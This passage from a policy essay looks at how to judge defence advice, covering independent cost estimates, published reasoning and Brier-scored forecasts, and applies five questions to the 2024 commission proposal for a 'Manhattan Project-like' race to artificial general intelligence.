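An armed service that wants a weapon has a reason to underestimate its cost. Congress therefore created the Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation in 2009. The office reports to the defence secretary and makes its own cost estimates for major programmes. Its analysts rely heavily on what similar weapons cost in the past.

The Sentinel nuclear missile shows how much this can help. In 2016 the Air Force expected the missile to cost about $62 billion, while the independent office estimated at least $85 billion. By 2024 the estimate had reached about $141 billion. These figures treat inflation differently, but the independent estimate was plainly closer, though still much too low.

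The method is harder to apply to military AI because few finished programmes are available for comparison. It also estimates only a programme's price and leaves out any harm from a rival's response.

### Published reasoning

Lord Cherwell's 1942 bombing memorandum set out its arithmetic, so his critics could check it. The government went ahead with the bombing anyway. Showing the reasoning behind advice therefore helps people find mistakes, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will correct them.

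Having to explain a judgement can also improve it. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability. They found that people think more self-critically if they know in advance that they will have to justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. An adviser who writes only for a defence secretary with well-known opinions knows what that reader wants to hear. Publishing advice gives it a more mixed audience, and secret advice could go to cleared reviewers from outside the department.

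### Scoring forecasts

A forecast that states a probability and a date can be scored later. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one adviser in 1960 had given an 80% chance that the Soviet Union would have more than 100 long-range missile launchers by mid-1961, and another had given 30%. The Soviet Union had four, so the first adviser would score 0.64 and the second 0.09. One forecast proves little, but scores from fifty would show which adviser is more reliable.

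Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, found that their forecasts were little better than chance and generally worse than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. Intelligence analysts can do better. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very accurate and, if anything, too cautious. In forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, working in teams and short training in probability both improved accuracy.

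Much advice on military AI is too vague to score. For example, the NSCAI warned that China could take the lead in AI within a decade but gave no probability.

Scoring advisers on the accuracy of their forecasts has a weakness in an arms race, because an adviser whose warning of a Chinese build-up helped to provoke it would still score well. Forecasts about what a rival has already built avoid this problem, since new intelligence can confirm or refute them before the rival has time to respond.

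### Five questions for the "Manhattan Project-like" proposal

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence. Readers can judge how well the commission supported that advice by asking five questions.

Advice is more reliable when advisers check for evidence that the rival is racing. The commission showed that China was investing heavily in AI, but not that it had a crash programme. It could have looked for signs of one, as Roland Inlow's CIA analysts did with Soviet missiles. A Chinese crash programme would probably need enormous data centres with their own power supply, and its leading researchers might stop publishing.

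Advice is more reliable when it counts the costs of what it recommends. The commission gave no total price for its recommendation and left out the danger of Chinese sabotage or escalation, the risk of losing control of the system, and the delay to other defence orders if AI suppliers got priority.

AI, cloud and data-centre companies would have gained from the proposal, and one commissioner was advising Palantir's chief executive. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a reason to want support from people with nothing to gain. The objection from Schmidt and Alexandr Wang deserves extra weight because both stood to benefit from more government spending on AI.

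The proposal does best on the question of who could check it, because the commission published its report and outsiders could compare the recommendation with the evidence. Congress could also have asked the intelligence agencies for a joint estimate of China's programme, including any dissents, before approving any money. An independent cost estimate would have had to wait until somebody had a design.

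Advice is more reliable when it states what evidence would change it. The recommendation did not specify any finding that should lead Congress to slow or stop the programme. Such a finding might be that intelligence agencies had searched thoroughly for a Chinese crash programme and found none, or that Chinese companies kept matching American models within months, so that no lead lasted. The original Manhattan Project had no such condition either, and it continued after the German threat had ended.
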